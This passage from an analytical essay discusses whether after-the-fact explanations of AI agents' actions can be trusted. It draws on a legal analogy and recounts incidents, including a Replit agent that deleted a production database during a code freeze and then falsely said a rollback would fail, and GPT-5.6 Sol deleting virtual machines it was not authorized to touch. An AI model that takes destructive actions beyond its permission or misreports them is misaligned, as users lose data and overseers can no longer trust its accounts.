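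The analogy also fails for irreversible acts. After a remand, an agency can usually return the money or reconsider the license, so judicial review can come after the agency acts. If the researcher's spreadsheet is gone, she learns something about the agent by showing that it invented its reading afterwards, but she does not recover her data. A safeguard for an agent that can delete files therefore has to work before the agent acts.

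A smaller difference is who offers the late reading. The courts distrusted such readings partly because they came from lawyers and not from the officials who had acted. The model that answers the researcher is usually the same one that deleted the file, so Roberts's remark in *Regents* that the problem was "the timing, not the speaker" applies more easily. But if the researcher asks a day later in a new conversation, the model may have only the log to go on, which puts it in much the same position as a lawyer who has just taken over the case.

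### The Replit database and later deletions

In July 2025, an AI agent that had deleted a live database confessed instead of offering an excuse. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent, which was made by Replit, whose software builds applications from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the database during a "code and action freeze", when it should not have changed anything. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

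According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent confirmed it, listed what it had done, and said it had panicked. Fortune reported that the agent wrongly told Lemkin a rollback would not restore the data.

The freeze left little room for argument about what Lemkin had meant. But the agent's confession was also an after-the-fact account, and it deserves the same caution as an excuse. Lemkin's question already contained the answer, and chatbots tend to agree with their users. People use "panic" to explain their own mistakes, and the agent's use of the word does not establish what happened inside the model. Lemkin could check the agent's claim about the rollback, and it was false. The deletion is well established because the data was missing, regardless of how the agent described its state of mind.

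OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more recent incident that is closer to the researcher's case. A user authorized the model GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. When the model couldn't find those names in the place it searched, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It stopped programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost.

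OpenAI attributes this kind of behavior to overeagerness and to reading instructions so permissively that the model treats anything the user has not clearly prohibited as allowed. It found that seriously objectionable actions were rare but more common in the new model than in its predecessor. If the model had noted beforehand that any three machines would do, the note would have been good evidence of how it chose which machines to delete. But it would not have justified the deletion, because no reasonable reading of "1, 2 and 3" includes 5, 6 and 7.

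Sometimes an agent is not acting on any reading of its instructions. Soon after the release of GPT-5.6, developers complained that it had deleted their files. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described three of these complaints. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, explained that in the most common pattern, users had given the model full access to their computers without the usual protections (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model tried to create a temporary directory by changing the setting that identifies the user's home directory, and then deleted the home directory by mistake.

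If that is right, a later claim that the model deleted those files because it read "clean up" to cover them would be false, even if that reading sounded reasonable. Sottiaux's explanation also came afterwards, from a company with an interest in calling the deletions an "honest mistake". But it draws on several cases and describes a specific error that other engineers can look for. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that OpenAI was adding safeguards and directing users toward safer permission settings.

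### Rules on asking before acting

OpenAI's published rules for its models, the *Model Spec*, are meant to resolve misunderstandings before they do damage. Under these rules, a model that is unsure what the user wants should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. When it is taking actions and the user's goals are unclear, it should minimize harm that can't be undone.

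For longer tasks, OpenAI wants the user and the model to agree on a "scope of autonomy" that covers what the model may do, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. The model should stay within that scope even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. The scope should be on record in a structured form, with fields such as the permitted tools and the maximum cost, and should include a time limit. It works like a prior reading that the user has seen and approved, so the agent can't choose it afterwards to fit the outcome. It is also a real delegation, with limits that someone can check later.

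In one *Model Spec* example, a user wants to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotions. The recommended response is to show the user the list of newsletters first, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. The researcher's agent could similarly have moved the files to a holding folder. Its reading of "clean up" would then hardly have mattered, because she could have put the spreadsheet back.

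These are rules for how the models should behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow them, so it also uses technical limits. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two for Codex. A sandbox restricts what the agent can do, and an approval policy determines when it must ask, for example before it uses the network or runs a command outside a trusted set. By default, the sandbox confines edits to the current workspace. That protects the rest of the researcher's computer, but the safety of a spreadsheet inside the project folder depends on the approval policy and the model's own caution. OpenAI has tried to train GPT-5.3-Codex to be cautious by rewarding it for leaving a simulated user's edits alone when they conflicted with its work.

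Asking can also cause problems. OpenAI warns that people who have to confirm trivial steps may start approving everything automatically. In one test of GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats asking for permission as avoiding the task if the instruction was already clear.

The harm a mistake would do is a better guide to when an agent should ask than how confident it is in its reading. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the researcher did not want the spreadsheet deleted, and that repeating the survey would take 100 hours. The expected loss from deleting it without asking is then 10 hours, while asking would take her a few seconds. Even if a matching prior reading reduced the chance of a mistake to about 1 percent, the expected loss would still be about an hour. For a temporary file that her computer can recreate in a minute, the expected loss at a 10 percent chance of a mistake is six seconds, and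 the agent should just delete it.
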